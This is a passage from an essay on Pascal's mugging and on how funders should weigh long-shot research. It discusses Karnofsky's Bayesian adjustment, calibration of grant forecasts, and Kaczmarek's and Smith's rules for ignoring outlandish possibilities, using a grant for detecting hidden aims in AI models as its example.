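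His argument extends Lewis's voting example. Suppose an election affects *N* people and your chance of deciding it is about 1/*N*. The chance is one in 10 million in a country of 10 million and would be one in 10 billion in a world state of 10 billion, but the number of people who benefit grows as fast as the chance shrinks. If voting is worthwhile in the country, it is hard to see why it wouldn't be in the world state. Chappell likewise thinks that if statistical models built on long observation gave an imaginary asteroid-tracking programme a one-in-a-trillion chance of preventing extinction, we should multiply that chance by the stakes and act on the answer.

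The mugger's odds aren't grounded in frequencies, a tested model or an understood mechanism. Chappell counts odds as Pascalian when they are both tiny and "more or less made up", so that they could easily be wrong by many orders of magnitude. Odds don't count as Pascalian if they are grounded or if they aren't ridiculously small.

The chance of a fair coin landing heads 30 times in a row is 1 in 1,073,741,824. We can trust that figure without ever having seen it happen, because we know how coins behave. We also gave the man with the spell one chance in a billion, but we only assumed that number for the example. If you met him, nothing you know would favour one in a billion over one in 10<sup>20</sup>.

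But a variant of the example is harder for Chappell. Suppose you think there is a one in 1,000 chance that spells like this man's work one time in a million, and that otherwise they never work. Your overall probability is then one in a billion, and an expected-value maximiser has no reason to treat it differently from the coin's. Someone who still prefers the warlord's offer must either think the man's chance of success is lower than one in a billion, or care about something that expected value leaves out.

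Lewis replied to Chappell that weak grounding is a reasonable worry but doesn't call for a separate rule. If an estimate has little evidence behind it, we should lower it, perhaps by starting from a sceptical position or by discounting it according to how far it is from solid evidence. Someone who finds the idea of an AI catastrophe outlandish might cut the risk estimates by orders of magnitude, but they should then accept the lower figure and not also dismiss it as Pascalian.

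The funder can follow this advice easily. If it distrusts its staff and cuts their estimate from 5% to 1%, the project prevents the equivalent of 200 deaths in expectation, so the safe grant, at 500, is better. But the funder can't learn from Lewis or from the arithmetic whether to cut the estimate to 4%, 1% or one in a million.

### Karnofsky's adjustment

Chappell referred to a method for making such cuts that Karnofsky had published in *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), five years before his essay on hits-based giving. Karnofsky wrote the piece for GiveWell, the charity evaluator he co-founded. In it, he argued against donors who multiplied together a string of rough guesses and gave to the charity with the highest result. Someone who reasoned that way, he wrote, would let a child drown to save a $1,000 suit if a wild guess suggested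 that $1,000 of medical research would save two lives.

A simpler case is the choice between a new restaurant with three online reviews averaging five stars and an older one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the second score more. BeerAdvocate, a site that ranks beers, accounted for this by adding ten imaginary reviews to every beer, each equal to the site's average of 3.66. With these added, three five-star reviews give a beer a score of 3.97, while 200 reviews averaging 4.75 give it 4.70.

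Karnofsky's method does the same for estimates of how much good an action will do. It starts from a prior, which is what you would expect of the action before seeing the estimate, given your experience of similar actions. In his example the prior is a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a mean of 0 and a spread (standard deviation) of 1. Zero is the value of an average action. The estimate is *x*, and its error also follows a bell curve, with spread *s*. Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, then gives an average of the two in which each counts in proportion to 1 divided by the square of its spread. The prior has weight 1 and the estimate has weight 1/*s*<sup>2</sup>, so the adjusted value is

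(0 × 1 + *x* × 1/*s*<sup>2</sup>) ÷ (1 + 1/*s*<sup>2</sup>) = *x* ÷ (1 + *s*<sup>2</sup>)

An estimate of 10 is worth 9.9 if *s* is 0.1, 5 if *s* is 1, and about 0.1 if *s* is 10.

In a mugging, Karnofsky argues, the claim is so rough that the true value could as easily be 0 as 2*x*. The error is then as large as the claim itself. Putting *s* = *x* gives

*x* ÷ (1 + *x*<sup>2</sup>)

which is just under 1/*x*. A claim of 1 is worth 0.5, a claim of 10 is worth about 0.1, and a claim of a million is worth about a millionth. So a threat to harm 100 people should count for less than a threat to harm one, and a threat to harm 3↑↑↑3 people should count for practically nothing.

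Even if Pascal assumes a 99.99% chance that the mugger's claim is worthless, which many people would think cautious enough, a claim of a million is worth 100. That is 100 million times what Karnofsky's formula allows. Under the formula, the mugger makes his offer worse by promising more. Pascal's experience of what actions usually achieve gives him a reason to value the offer this way, besides wanting to keep his wallet.

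Larger claims end up worth less only if the error *s* grows faster than the square root of the claim *x*. If *s* grew with the square root of *x*, the adjusted value would level off just below 1. If *s* stayed at 10 whatever the mugger promised, every claim would keep about a hundredth of its value, and he could win by multiplying his offer by a few hundred.

The formula discounts an estimate less when other independent estimates agree with it. With *n* independent estimates in agreement, *s*<sup>2</sup> falls to *s*<sup>2</sup>/*n*, so a hundred estimates of 10, each with a spread of 10, would raise the adjusted value from 0.1 to 5. Karnofsky therefore gives most weight to conclusions that several unrelated lines of argument support. But he thinks it is rarely possible to work through the formula for a real charity, and says he trusts the intuitions behind it more than the formula itself.

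### The shape of the prior

The philosopher Toby Ord, commenting on the essay, agreed that donors should adjust their estimates but objected that a bell curve is the wrong prior for the mugger's case. A bell curve has thin tails, so extreme values quickly become almost impossible. *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* (Kaas 2013) develops this objection into a long reply. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which had an obvious interest in the answer, funded the work.

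Under Karnofsky's prior, a value of 10 is about 5 × 10<sup>21</sup> times less probable than a value of 0. Kaas argues that choosing such a prior settles the question before any evidence comes in. The prior also fits poorly with the known facts about charities. He quotes the researcher Carl Shulman, who observes that vaccination in poor countries seems to save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical spending in rich ones. A bell curve gives a charity only one chance in hundreds of billions of being more than seven spreads above the middle. In one of Karnofsky's own examples, the prior and the error both have a spread of 1, and the estimate is 10. Such an estimate should turn up only about once in a trillion times, so anyone who saw one should suspect that the prior or the stated error was wrong. If the error had a spread of 10, the same estimate would be unremarkable.

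A log-normal prior, in which the logarithm of the value follows a bell curve, has fatter tails. Suppose the logarithms of the value and of the error both have a spread of 1. The adjusted value is then about 1.3 times the square root of the claim, so a claim of 10,000 is worth about 130 and a claim of a million about 1,300. Large claims are still cut severely, but a bigger claim is always worth more, so the mugger can win again. Karnofsky said that a log-normal prior would fit easily into his framework. It does if the error in the logarithm grows in proportion to the logarithm of the claim, because the adjusted value then never rises above 2.3. If that error stays constant, his main conclusion fails.

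Kaas also tries a prior with a still fatter tail for the number of lives a project saves per $1 million. One project in 1,000 saves at least 1,000 lives, and one in a million saves at least 100,000. Odds of one in a million need not rule out a claim to run such a project, because nearly all of the million would be projects that nobody expects to save many lives, and knowing what a project is for is enough to exclude them. People overcome worse odds when they recognise a friend in a foreign city. The odds against a given passer-by being that friend may be billions to one, but a good look is enough because it provides evidence with a very high likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false.

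Kaas tests how low a sceptic's prior really is by imagining a magic coin that always lands heads if humanity has a vast future that we could lose or protect, and is otherwise fair. If 40 heads in a row would convince a sceptic, their prior can't have been much below one in a trillion. For many sceptics, that prior would be far too high to offset the stakes that longtermists claim.

He also objects to counting the prior twice. Suppose an honest analyst makes a raw estimate of 10 with an error of 1, allows for the rarity of large successes, and reports 5. A reader with the same prior should accept the 5, but one who applies the formula again will get 2.5. This could easily happen to the funder, whose staff presumably knew that most research fails when they settled on 5%.

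Karnofsky replied in the comments that he agreed with the title. His adjustment counted against a charity that relies on the size of the stakes and offers no strong argument that it can make a difference, not against every charity that works on existential risk. But he denied that a very low prior must be a mistake. If someone picks a random whole number between 1 and 10<sup>100</sup>, you give each number about one chance in 10<sup>100</sup>, but you still believe them when they announce the result.

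Evidence can quickly overturn a very low prior. For example, when someone announces the number they picked, the announcement is strong evidence because they would almost certainly not have named that number if they had picked another. The mugger's promise is different because a liar can name an enormous reward as easily as an honest magician can. Evidence for an extraordinary claim has to be hard to produce if the claim is false, and a working experiment usually meets that condition better than a promise does.

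Karnofsky and Kaas nearly agreed on where their views differ. For Karnofsky, the crucial question is whether the probability of having at least a certain impact falls faster than the impact rises, and he thinks any prior for which it doesn't has unacceptable consequences. Kaas answers that a probability has to come from a model of the world and can't be chosen for the decisions it leads to. Under the priors based on Occam's razor that troubled Yudkowsky, the probability doesn't fall fast enough. The adjustment therefore doesn't solve the original mugging, because it assumes a fast enough fall, which a solution would have to justify. It still explains well why an unsupported estimate deserves less trust than a supported one.

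Karnofsky later went further than Lewis would. In GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty*, he argues that the estimate with the shakier reasoning of two should get less weight, even if it already includes an adjustment for that weakness. If the adjustment was complete, this counts the same weakness twice. Few people can be sure they have adjusted enough, so a funder may have good reason to be more cautious than its own figures would justify. But the reason is that the figures may be too high, which Lewis's approach already allows for.

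### Sixty grants at 5%

A funder can check its 5% estimates by counting successes, without settling the shape of the prior. If it makes 60 independent grants, each with a 5% chance of success, it should expect about three successes. The chance of none is 0.95<sup>60</sup>, or 4.6%, so a funder that got no successes from 60 such grants would have good reason to think its estimates were too high.

| True chance of success per grant | Expected successes in 60 grants | Chance of no successes |
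|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3 | 4.6% |
| 2% | 1.2 | 30% |
| 0.1% | 0.06 | 94% |
| 10<sup>-16</sup> | 6 × 10<sup>-15</sup> | almost exactly 100% |

The test is good at catching large errors. Three successes in 60 grants would be compatible with any true rate from about 1% to 14%, and would rule out a rate of one in a million for practical purposes. The test is much worse at catching the smaller errors that matter most to this funder, whose project needs a 2.5% chance of success to match the safe grant. If the true rate were 2%, the funder would still see three or more successes about 12% of the time. With 600 grants, the funder would expect 30 successes at a rate of 5% and 12 at a rate of 2%, and would seldom confuse the two. But at $1 million each, even 60 grants would cost more than the $40 million that Open Philanthropy planned for its 2025 call.

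The grants' outcomes also have to be independent. Suppose there is a 50% chance that all the projects share a false assumption and will fail, and that otherwise each has an independent 10% chance of success. Each project's overall chance of success is still 5%, but the chance that all 60 fail rises from 4.6% to just over 50%. A funder that backs 60 versions of one idea will therefore learn little about its forecasting from a run of failures.

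No record of this kind could test odds of 10<sup>-16</sup>. Someone would need to pay about 10 quadrillion muggers before expecting a single reward, and would need about 30 quadrillion failures to show with 95% confidence that the true odds were no higher than 10<sup>-16</sup>. We would expect 60 failures, or even 60 billion, whether the odds were 10<sup>-16</sup>, 10<sup>-30</sup> or zero. A model can still support odds that small. The chance of 53 heads in a row is about 10<sup>-16</sup>, and we can check the model behind it with a few thousand tosses, but we have no model of the mugger's magic to check.

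### How well funders predict results

Open Philanthropy's staff have attached forecasts to their grants for years. Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, analysed 743 forecasts that had come due and that staff had marked true or false. The forecasts of 10% or less averaged 6%, and 12% of them came true. So the staff's low probabilities were too low by a factor of about two, which is far smaller than the errors of many orders of magnitude that Chappell has in mind.

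These forecasts are encouraging evidence, but not very strong. The person who made a forecast usually scored it too, and hundreds of overdue forecasts had not been scored. Many forecasts were about things like whether a grantee would hire staff or whether the funder would want to renew the grant, which are easier to judge than whether a new scientific method will work. The staff were also better at getting the overall frequencies right than at telling likely events from unlikely ones. Their Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and what happened, was 0.217, compared with 0.25 for someone who always answered 50%. Prieto notes that staff made most forecasts in seconds or minutes.

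A funder that correctly estimates how often its grants succeed can answer the charge that its odds are made up, even if it can't predict which ones will. But to choose well between proposals, it needs to judge which are more likely to succeed, and the evidence that experts can do this is weak.

Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, reviews studies of grant scores. In one study of 6,873 grants from the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, a grant that led to a highly cited paper had a better score than one that did not about 52% of the time, barely better than chance. In an Australian study, only 9% of 2,705 applications would have won funding regardless of which reviewers assessed them. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* discusses a more favourable analysis of 130,000 US health grants, which linked better scores to more citations and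 patents. But a reanalysis found that this held only for the top 2% of scores. Between 2% and 20%, where agencies usually set the funding cutoff, the scores had almost no predictive value.

Studies of funded grants also miss the rejected applications, some of which may have been the worst. Wang avoided this problem by following 10,625 papers that a machine-learning conference had rejected. Those with the highest average scores gained more citations than a random selection would have. Wang also selected papers that one reviewer had liked much more than the other reviewers had. When the number selected equaled 10% of the year's accepted papers, these did no better than the random selection, to within five percentile points. Averaging several opinions therefore seems to help, and a funder should be wary of relying on one enthusiastic staff member. However, citations are a poor measure of whether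 an idea worked, and a conference paper reports finished work while a proposal describes a plan.

Tests on AI research address the question of what will work more directly. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) showed pairs of ideas to 25 specialists in natural language processing and asked which would perform better on a set of benchmarks. Majority votes of five specialists were right for 48.9% of the 45 pairs, no better than chance, although with so few pairs their real accuracy could be anywhere from about 35% to 63%. A language model that Wen and colleagues had trained on the results of earlier papers was right for 64.4% of the same pairs. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained a much smaller model that was right for 77.1%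 of a different set of pairs. GPT-5, without that training, was right for 61.1% of that set.

So past results do contain information about which ideas will work, even if experts use it poorly. But both studies took their ideas mainly from published papers, which leave out most failed projects. The studies show how to rank two ideas, but a funder can't use them to determine whether the better one has a 5% or a 50% chance of success.

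A persuasive account of how a project would work may also be a poor guide to whether it will work. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026), the best model identified the mechanism behind a future scientific advance 79.2% of the time, when guessing would have scored 25%. Asked whether particular advances would happen, the leading models were right 43.5% to 52.6% of the time. Always answering no would have scored 57%. Human specialists may not share this weakness, but if they do, it matters to funders, whose staff spend much of their time reading persuasive accounts of this kind.

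Researchers' own expectations are not much help either. Vingre's *Funding high-risk research* describes an evaluation of an Austrian programme that gives small grants for risky ideas. A large majority of applicants thought their project might well not succeed as planned, yet only about a quarter of those who won grants later reported that it had failed to meet its original aims. The applicants may have been too pessimistic, or the winners may have judged their own results generously. A project can also meet its aims without producing the rare result that justifies a programme of long shots, so a 5% estimate means little until the funder has written down what counts as success.

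### A field with no record

Some fields can build a record quickly. The Agency Fund's *Prediction Tournament*, whose first round opens in December 2026, will score forecasts of randomised social science trials against results the forecasters have not seen. Hundreds of such trials have similar designs and plans published in advance, so a forecaster can learn how often a given kind of programme works.

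A test that detects hidden aims in AI models has no established reference class. The funder could compare the project with other alignment grants, new machine learning methods, or early-stage research across all sciences, and these probably have very different success rates. Nobody has a long record of alignment projects with success defined in advance. The 5% is therefore a judgement by informed people rather than a measured frequency.

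Karnofsky had the same difficulty with charities, and a reader's calculation in the comments on GiveWell's essay shows how much can depend on the choice. Suppose a charity that claims to save a life for $100 would be among the best 5% of its kind. A typical charity of that kind saves a life for about $4,500 if the middle 95% differ in cost-effectiveness by a factor of 10,000, but for about $260 if they differ by a factor of only 10. A donor who trusts the $4,500 figure will be far more sceptical of the $100 claim than one who trusts the $260 figure.

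The choice of comparable projects could also reverse the funder's decision. The staff expect the project to prevent the equivalent of 1,000 deaths. Suppose their estimate has an error with a spread of 500 and doesn't yet account for how such projects usually turn out. If comparable projects prevent 500 deaths on average, with a spread of 250, Karnofsky's method gives the estimate a fifth of the weight. The adjusted value is then 600, and the project still beats the safe grant. If comparable projects prevent only 200 deaths on average, with the same spread, the adjusted value is 360, and the safe grant is better. A bell curve describes research only crudely, since a few successes may account for most of the value, but with any prior the answer will depend on which projects the funder considers comparable.

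Even so, the uncertainty about the 5% has limits that Pascal's doesn't. The estimate can't be more than 20 times too low, because no probability exceeds 100%, and a few dozen grants would show whether it was hundreds of times too high. The value of success is harder to check. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) learned little from past forecasts of ten years or more, partly because many were too vague to score. The funder's figure of 20,000 deaths relies on a long-range forecast of the risk from AI, and Thorstad demands better evidence for such estimates.

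## Whether success would fit what we know of the world

If the researchers build a test that detects hidden aims, some of their colleagues may be surprised, but nobody will have to rethink how the world works, as everyone would if the mugger delivered quadrillions of happy days from the Seventh Dimension. Some philosophers think this is the real difference between the two bets, and that it would remain even if the odds were the same.

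### Unlikely events that could easily happen

A fair coin has only a one in 1,024 chance of landing heads ten times in a row, but if it did, every toss would be an ordinary one. The philosopher Duncan Pritchard drew attention to such events in *Risk* (2015), where he proposed judging a risk by how easily the feared event could happen instead of by its probability.

He measures this with possible worlds, which are complete ways things might have been. A world is close if little about the actual world would have to change to produce it, and distant if a great deal would. Most improbable events happen only in distant worlds, but some happen in close ones. Pritchard (2020), in *Anti-risk Virtue Epistemology*, compares a lottery ticket with a bet on North Korea to win the football World Cup. Even if the odds were similar, the ticket would win if a few balls fell differently, while the team would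 need a series of remarkable events. He suggests that this is why people buy lottery tickets but don't make bets like the one on North Korea.

Ebert, Smith and Durbach (2020), in *Varieties of Risk*, tested one of Pritchard's examples on 105 people. A hidden bomb will explode if six particular numbers come up in the national lottery. A second bomb will explode if the weakest horse wins the Grand National by at least ten furlongs, a very weak football team beats Manchester United by at least ten goals, and the Queen spontaneously speaks a sentence of Polish in her next speech. The stated odds are 14 million to one for both, but Pritchard considers the lottery bomb far riskier. Most participants judged the risks equal, although they tended to prefer the second bomb.

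They may have preferred the second bomb because they didn't believe the stated odds. A bookmaker quoted Ebert and colleagues 5,000 to 1 for a result like the football score. If all three events were that unlikely and independent, the second bomb would have about one chance in 125 billion of exploding, making it roughly 9,000 times safer than the first. Yang (2019) objects more generally that nobody has given a good reason to worry about how close a possibility is as well as how probable it is.

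### Ignoring distant worlds

Kaczmarek uses distance to explain why he would refuse the man with the spell but play the warlord's game. We don't know in advance which world will turn out to be actual, so he measures distance from a person's model of the world, their best understanding of the laws of nature, of history and of what is already under way. The more an outcome would force them to change that model, the more distant it is. His first principle, "Far-Enough to Ignore", permits a decision-maker to ignore worlds that are distant enough.

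Changes to the laws of nature do the most to make an outcome outlandish. If invisible goblins pulled things to the ground, rockets would still need fuel and bees would still pollinate flowers, but we would be badly wrong about what kind of world we live in. An outcome can also be outlandish without breaking any law. If you are a brain in a vat, the laws of nature may be just as you think, but most of what you believe about your life is false, including that there is a dog asleep at your feet.

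The principle runs into trouble when someone is torn between rival theories. String theory and loop quantum gravity are competing accounts of how gravity works at the smallest scales. Suppose you think each is 50% likely to be right, and that some event has a distance of 1 if string theory is right and 100 if loop quantum gravity is. Its expected distance is

(0.5 × 1) + (0.5 × 100) = 50.5

That is halfway to outlandish, but such an event isn't always safe to ignore. You plainly shouldn't switch on a machine that will do nothing if loop quantum gravity is right but could otherwise destroy the world.

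A second example gives an even stranger result. It has three possible events and three models, and you may ignore any event whose expected distance is above 100.

| Event | Distance in model 1 (49% likely) | Distance in model 2 (49% likely) | Distance in model 3 (2% likely) | Expected distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 200 | 200 | 102.49 |
| B | 100 | 100 | 1 | 98.02 |
| C | 200 | 1 | 200 | 102.49 |

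The principle lets you ignore A and C and act as if B were certain, even though you give only a 2% chance to the one model that makes B an easy possibility. B has the lowest average distance because it is never very distant, while A and C are each close in one of the models you take seriously and very distant in the other.

### Outcomes that need a model you scarcely believe

Kaczmarek concludes that probability has to play some part, but he applies it to models instead of events. In his revised account, an outcome is outlandish if it happens only in models that together receive a tiny share of your confidence. You may ignore outlandish outcomes, but not the machine in your garage, because you are 50% confident in the theory under which it destroys the world.

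The spell working and the snow falling may be equally improbable, but models we firmly believe allow for cold snaps, while only models we hardly believe allow for magical rescues in other dimensions. You can therefore treat the man's offer as a certain loss of your pocket change, but you still need to work out the expected value of the warlord's.

This works only if models allow no exceptions. If your ordinary model of the world allowed a miracle once in a billion cases, the spell would be a rare event within a model you believed, just like the snow. Kaczmarek accepts this, and thinks you can ignore a small chance that a magical model is true but not a small chance of magic within a model you accept.

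His principle can separate two bets that expected value treats alike. In the earlier case, you give a one in 1,000 chance to a model where such spells occasionally work, which makes the man's spell about as likely to succeed as a coin landing heads 30 times in a row. The principle lets you ignore the spell but not the coin, provided that one in 1,000 counts as a tiny share of your confidence. Kaczmarek doesn't say how small "tiny" is, so he still faces the difficulty of choosing a threshold, now for models instead of events. But he adds up your confidence in the models, so no one can dismiss a serious possibility by dividing it into many negligible ones.

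The principle stops a mugger from winning just by raising the reward. His story may be believable at first, but under your model of the world there is a limit to what any one person can do, and a large enough promise will exceed it. The principle doesn't protect you from every swindle, since the warlord might destroy the medicine even if it snows.

It also doesn't get rid of fanaticism. A prize that depends on 332 heads in a row has about one chance in 10<sup>100</sup> of being paid, but nothing about the coin is outlandish, so you still have to count the prize. Kosonen's *Expected Value Fanaticism* describes a related approach that might go further, in which you rule out everything you know won't happen and then maximise expected value. If you know the man has no magic, you can refuse him. But if you also know the coin won't land heads 332 times in a row, you can refuse that bet too, and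 the approach no longer separates magic from very bad odds.

### Smith's test of normality

Martin Smith, who helped design the bomb survey, had already proposed a rule similar to Kaczmarek's. Smith's *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory* ranks possibilities by how abnormal they would be. A possibility is abnormal if, given your evidence, it would need much more explanation than its opposite. It would let you ignore possibilities above some threshold of abnormality and calculate expected value from the rest.

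Suppose you are about to book a trip abroad and wonder whether you have early Lyme disease, an illness spread by ticks. If you have no symptoms and, as far as you know, no tick has bitten you, it would be hard to explain how you could have the disease, so you may ignore the possibility. It would be easier to explain if you found a tick bite. If you had a fever and a rash, being free of the disease would need some explanation too. In either case, you might have to take into account the possibility that you have it.

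Rarity alone doesn't make something abnormal. Some building materials release radon, a radioactive gas, but usually in minute amounts. If that is all you know, Smith thinks a high level in one batch would need no special explanation, so you can't ignore the danger. But if the batch had passed thorough tests, a high level would need a special explanation, and perhaps you could ignore the danger.

Kaczmarek expects to disagree with Smith about the warlord. He reads Smith's theory as letting you treat the chance of saving the children as zero, but he thinks you have to count it. The radon example suggests that whether Smith's theory allows this depends on your evidence. If you know only that snow is very rare in Los Angeles, Smith's reasoning doesn't let you ignore the chance of snow. If every forecast is for a warm week, snow would need an explanation, so you might be allowed to ignore the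 chance and keep your pocket change. Kaczmarek would still have you count it, because forecasts can be wrong even if the world works just as we think it does.

The two also seem to differ over Balfour's shopper, who can't choose between two shops because either drive might somehow lead to nuclear war. Smith argues that the shopper may ignore this possibility, since a war would take far more explaining than an uneventful trip. Kaczmarek's principle doesn't seem to let the shopper ignore it, because car crashes, diplomats and wars are all part of the world as we know it.

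But a test of normality can let people ignore too much. Ebert and colleagues describe how people commonly reason by checklist, as when you decide that you won't be late for work because your car is unlikely to break down and you are unlikely to get stuck in traffic. In Smith's theory, the possibility that at least one thing goes wrong is only as abnormal as the least abnormal of the individual failures. Suppose a research plan has 20 independent steps, each with a 95% chance of working, and each possible failure is abnormal enough to ignore. The funder could then treat success as certain, although the chance that all 20 steps work is only about 36%.

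### Permission to ignore

Both philosophers allow you to ignore these possibilities but don't require it. Kaczmarek leans towards letting people gamble on the fantastic if they want to, because magic is still a genuine possibility. He and Smith can therefore defend someone who keeps his wallet, but neither can show that Bostrom's Pascal was irrational to hand his over.

Kaczmarek admits that merely permitting people to ignore outlandish prizes also causes a problem. Suppose someone offers you two equally unlikely, outlandish bets, and the first pays twice as much as the second. You would be allowed to ignore the first prize but count the second, and so to choose the second bet, which is clearly worse. The problem would disappear if rationality required you to ignore both prizes.

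Smith suggests another way out, which is to break ties by ordinary expected value. In his theory you either count all the abnormal possibilities or set them all aside. Suppose two options are equally good in every normal situation, but the second causes a loss in one abnormal situation. If you set the abnormal situations aside, the options tie, and expected value favours the first.

### Ideas that once looked outlandish

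In 1912 Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents move. Most geologists rejected the idea until the 1960s, and it is now basic to their science. A funder in 1920 could have used Kaczmarek's principle to ignore the chance that Wegener was right. Kaczmarek grants that our understanding of the world may be badly flawed, but replies that it can be rational to act on false beliefs, especially if your evidence supports them. That may excuse the funder, but it doesn't make the principle a good guide to funding science, where overturning the accepted model can be the most valuable result.

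In *Crazy New Ideas*, Graham (2021) says that most implausible ideas are bad, but that a reasonable expert who proposes one knows how implausible it sounds and probably knows something other people don't. This is an investor's opinion, and he doesn't count how often such experts are wrong. Still, a funder can treat an expert's support as evidence for an unfamiliar model, and weigh that evidence before judging whether the outcome is outlandish.

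The answer also depends on how we divide possibilities into models. Yudkowsky's mugger claimed to have powers from outside the Matrix, which implies that our world is a simulation. If you think there is a 10% chance that it is, powerful beings outside the simulation are no longer outlandish. Enough added detail can make almost any story hard to believe, whether it is about a realistic research project or a simulation whose operators stop people in the street and ask for five dollars. It is therefore fairer to judge a bet only by what must be true for it to pay off. The mugger's victim would still have to believe that this particular man has vast powers and will use them as he says.

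### Is advanced AI outlandish?

Neither Kaczmarek nor Smith discusses AI, so applying their tests to the grant goes beyond what they wrote.

The project's success would easily fit what we know of the world, because finding a reliable test would be an ordinary scientific achievement. Success wouldn't be abnormal in Smith's sense just because most projects of this kind fail, just as a high radon level isn't abnormal merely because most levels are low. If several careful teams had already tried the same method and failed, a later success would need more explanation.

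The benefit is harder to classify, because the test is valuable mainly if an AI system could cause a catastrophe. No known law of nature rules this out. Human brains are physical systems that can plan and deceive, so there is no obvious reason a machine couldn't do the same. But an outcome can be consistent with the laws of nature and still be outlandish, as the brain in a vat shows, so it also matters how confident informed people are in models of the world where such AI exists.

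The 2025 and 2026 calls for AI safety research from Open Philanthropy and Schmidt Sciences suggest that some experts take the possibility of an AI catastrophe seriously. This evidence of expert opinion is indirect, since a fanatical funder would also pay for a remote chance, though a fanatic would be unlikely to share Open Philanthropy's caution about uncertain estimates. There is also some direct evidence of what machines can do. A language model did better than Wen and colleagues' panels of specialists at picking research ideas that would work. This is far from showing that AI could cause a catastrophe, but we can believe that a machine can outperform experts at part of their job without changing our picture of the world.

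On this evidence, advanced AI isn't outlandish in the way magic is. Kaczmarek's principle depends on each person's own confidence, though, so someone who has very little confidence in every model in which AI could cause a catastrophe may ignore the grant's benefit. They would need evidence about AI to justify that, not just the observation that the stakes are enormous and the project will probably fail.

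Smith's test could be easier for a sceptic to use. Without warning signs, an AI catastrophe might need so much explanation that a funder would be permitted to ignore it, as a traveller with no symptoms may ignore Lyme disease. A catastrophe would need less explanation if there were evidence that AI systems develop harmful aims that nobody gave them, just as Lyme disease needs less explanation after a tick bite. A funder without such evidence could still choose to count the possibility and make the grant.

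Some of the larger stakes are closer to the mugger's. Bostrom's estimate of 10<sup>52</sup> future lives assumes that computers across the reachable universe could support lives like ours. A funder who scarcely believes this may leave those lives out and still count the 8 billion people alive now, because Kaczmarek's principle applies to each outcome separately. The funder's estimate for the project to detect hidden aims depends only on those 8 billion. By contrast, the whole payoff of Wilkinson's positronium research depends on minds that might one day run on an exotic form of matter. A donor who gives it one chance in 10<sup>100</sup> because they scarcely believe such minds are possible may ignore it. But they have to count it if they think such minds are quite possible and that only very bad luck would keep the donation from making a difference.

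## Whether the bet can be revised as results come in

A funder can pay for a few months of research on the test for hidden aims, look at the results, and stop if they are poor, rather than hand over the whole $1 million and wait two years to learn whether the test works. Bostrom's Pascal gives up his wallet before the mugger has shown him anything. The chance to stop early can turn a losing bet into a good one, but only if projects that will succeed produce different early results from projects that will fail.

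### Odds and likelihood ratios

Bayes's rule is simplest when we write probabilities as odds. A 5% chance of success means odds of 1 to 19, since such projects fail 19 times for each time they succeed. To allow for new evidence, we multiply the odds by its likelihood ratio:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

If the project's odds of success are 1 to 19, a result that is 19 times as likely when a project will succeed as when it will fail raises those odds to 19 to 19, or an even chance.

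Evidence this strong can be easy to get. Suppose the researchers try an early version of their test on five models, each with a 50% chance of having a hidden aim, and it classifies all five correctly. A useless test would do this by luck one time in 32. If a sound test would do so 80% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 0.8 × 32 = 25.6, and the project's chance of success rises from 5% to about 57%. In practice the rise would probably be smaller, because a flawed method may work on simple models and fail on complicated ones.

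Pascal gave the mugger one chance in 10<sup>16</sup>, so he needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 10<sup>16</sup> to reach even odds. If we count each doubling of the odds as one bit of evidence, that is about 53 bits, compared with a little over four for the research project. Pascal also has to consider what else could explain a display of magic. He might be dreaming, or the mugger might be a skilled conjuror. If there is one chance in a million that something like this would produce the same display without any magic, the display is at most a million times more likely if the magic is real, and it can't raise Pascal's probability above about one in 10<sup>10</sup>. Asking for more displays won't help if the same conjuror could produce those too.

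Nobody could take in enough evidence to overcome a probability of one in a googolplex, because that would require more than a googol bits. Yudkowsky estimates that a century of experience could supply a likelihood ratio of at most 10 to the power of 10<sup>26</sup>, far short of the 10 to the power of 10<sup>100</sup> needed.

### When the sky opens

*Pascal's Muggle* shows what would happen to someone who held such a belief. A mugger offers to save a googolplex lives for five dollars, and his victim refuses because the chance of doing so much good is only about one in a googolplex. Blue fire then tears a gap in the sky. The victim accepts that the mugger has extraordinary powers, but still refuses to pay. He remains certain that the mugger is lying about the googolplex lives, and admits that nothing the mugger could do would change that.

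A few days later, a colleague at the physics institute where the victim works presents simple equations that explain dark energy and fit all the telescope data. The victim works out that, if the equations are right, our descendants could use dark energy to run computers that support about a googolplex people. Those people will never exist if we destroy ourselves first, so the equations imply that people alive today can affect a googolplex lives. The rule that was meant to keep the victim from giving the mugger five dollars therefore leads the victim to reject the equations, despite the excellent evidence for them.

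Yudkowsky then imagines a victim who responds to evidence and applies the leverage penalty, initially giving a promise to save 3↑↑↑3 lives one chance in 3↑↑↑3 of being true. When the sky opens, the victim judges the sight to be at least a billion times more likely if the mugger is telling the truth. The probability rises to a billion in 3↑↑↑3, which makes the offer worth a billion lives in expectation, so the victim pays. A larger promise would have made no difference, because under this penalty only the strength of the evidence matters. Yudkowsky thinks paying is less foolish than ignoring the sky, but he is uneasy about someone who pays while still believing that the mugger is almost certainly lying.

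Yudkowsky says he would pay too, but he would also conclude that his starting probability had been wrong. Suppose you give a claim one chance in 10<sup>100</sup> and then see evidence that is 10<sup>10</sup> times likelier if the claim is true. Bayes's rule raises the probability only to 10<sup>-90</sup>. But if your starting probabilities were any good, you should hardly ever see such strong evidence for something so improbable. Yudkowsky wouldn't expect it to happen to anyone younger than ten billion days, or about 27 million years. More likely, the evidence is weaker than it looks or the starting probability was far too low, so he would re-examine both.

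The mugger replies that if Yudkowsky would believe him after seeing the sky open, then Yudkowsky can't think the chance is as low as one in 3↑↑↑3 and should pay now.

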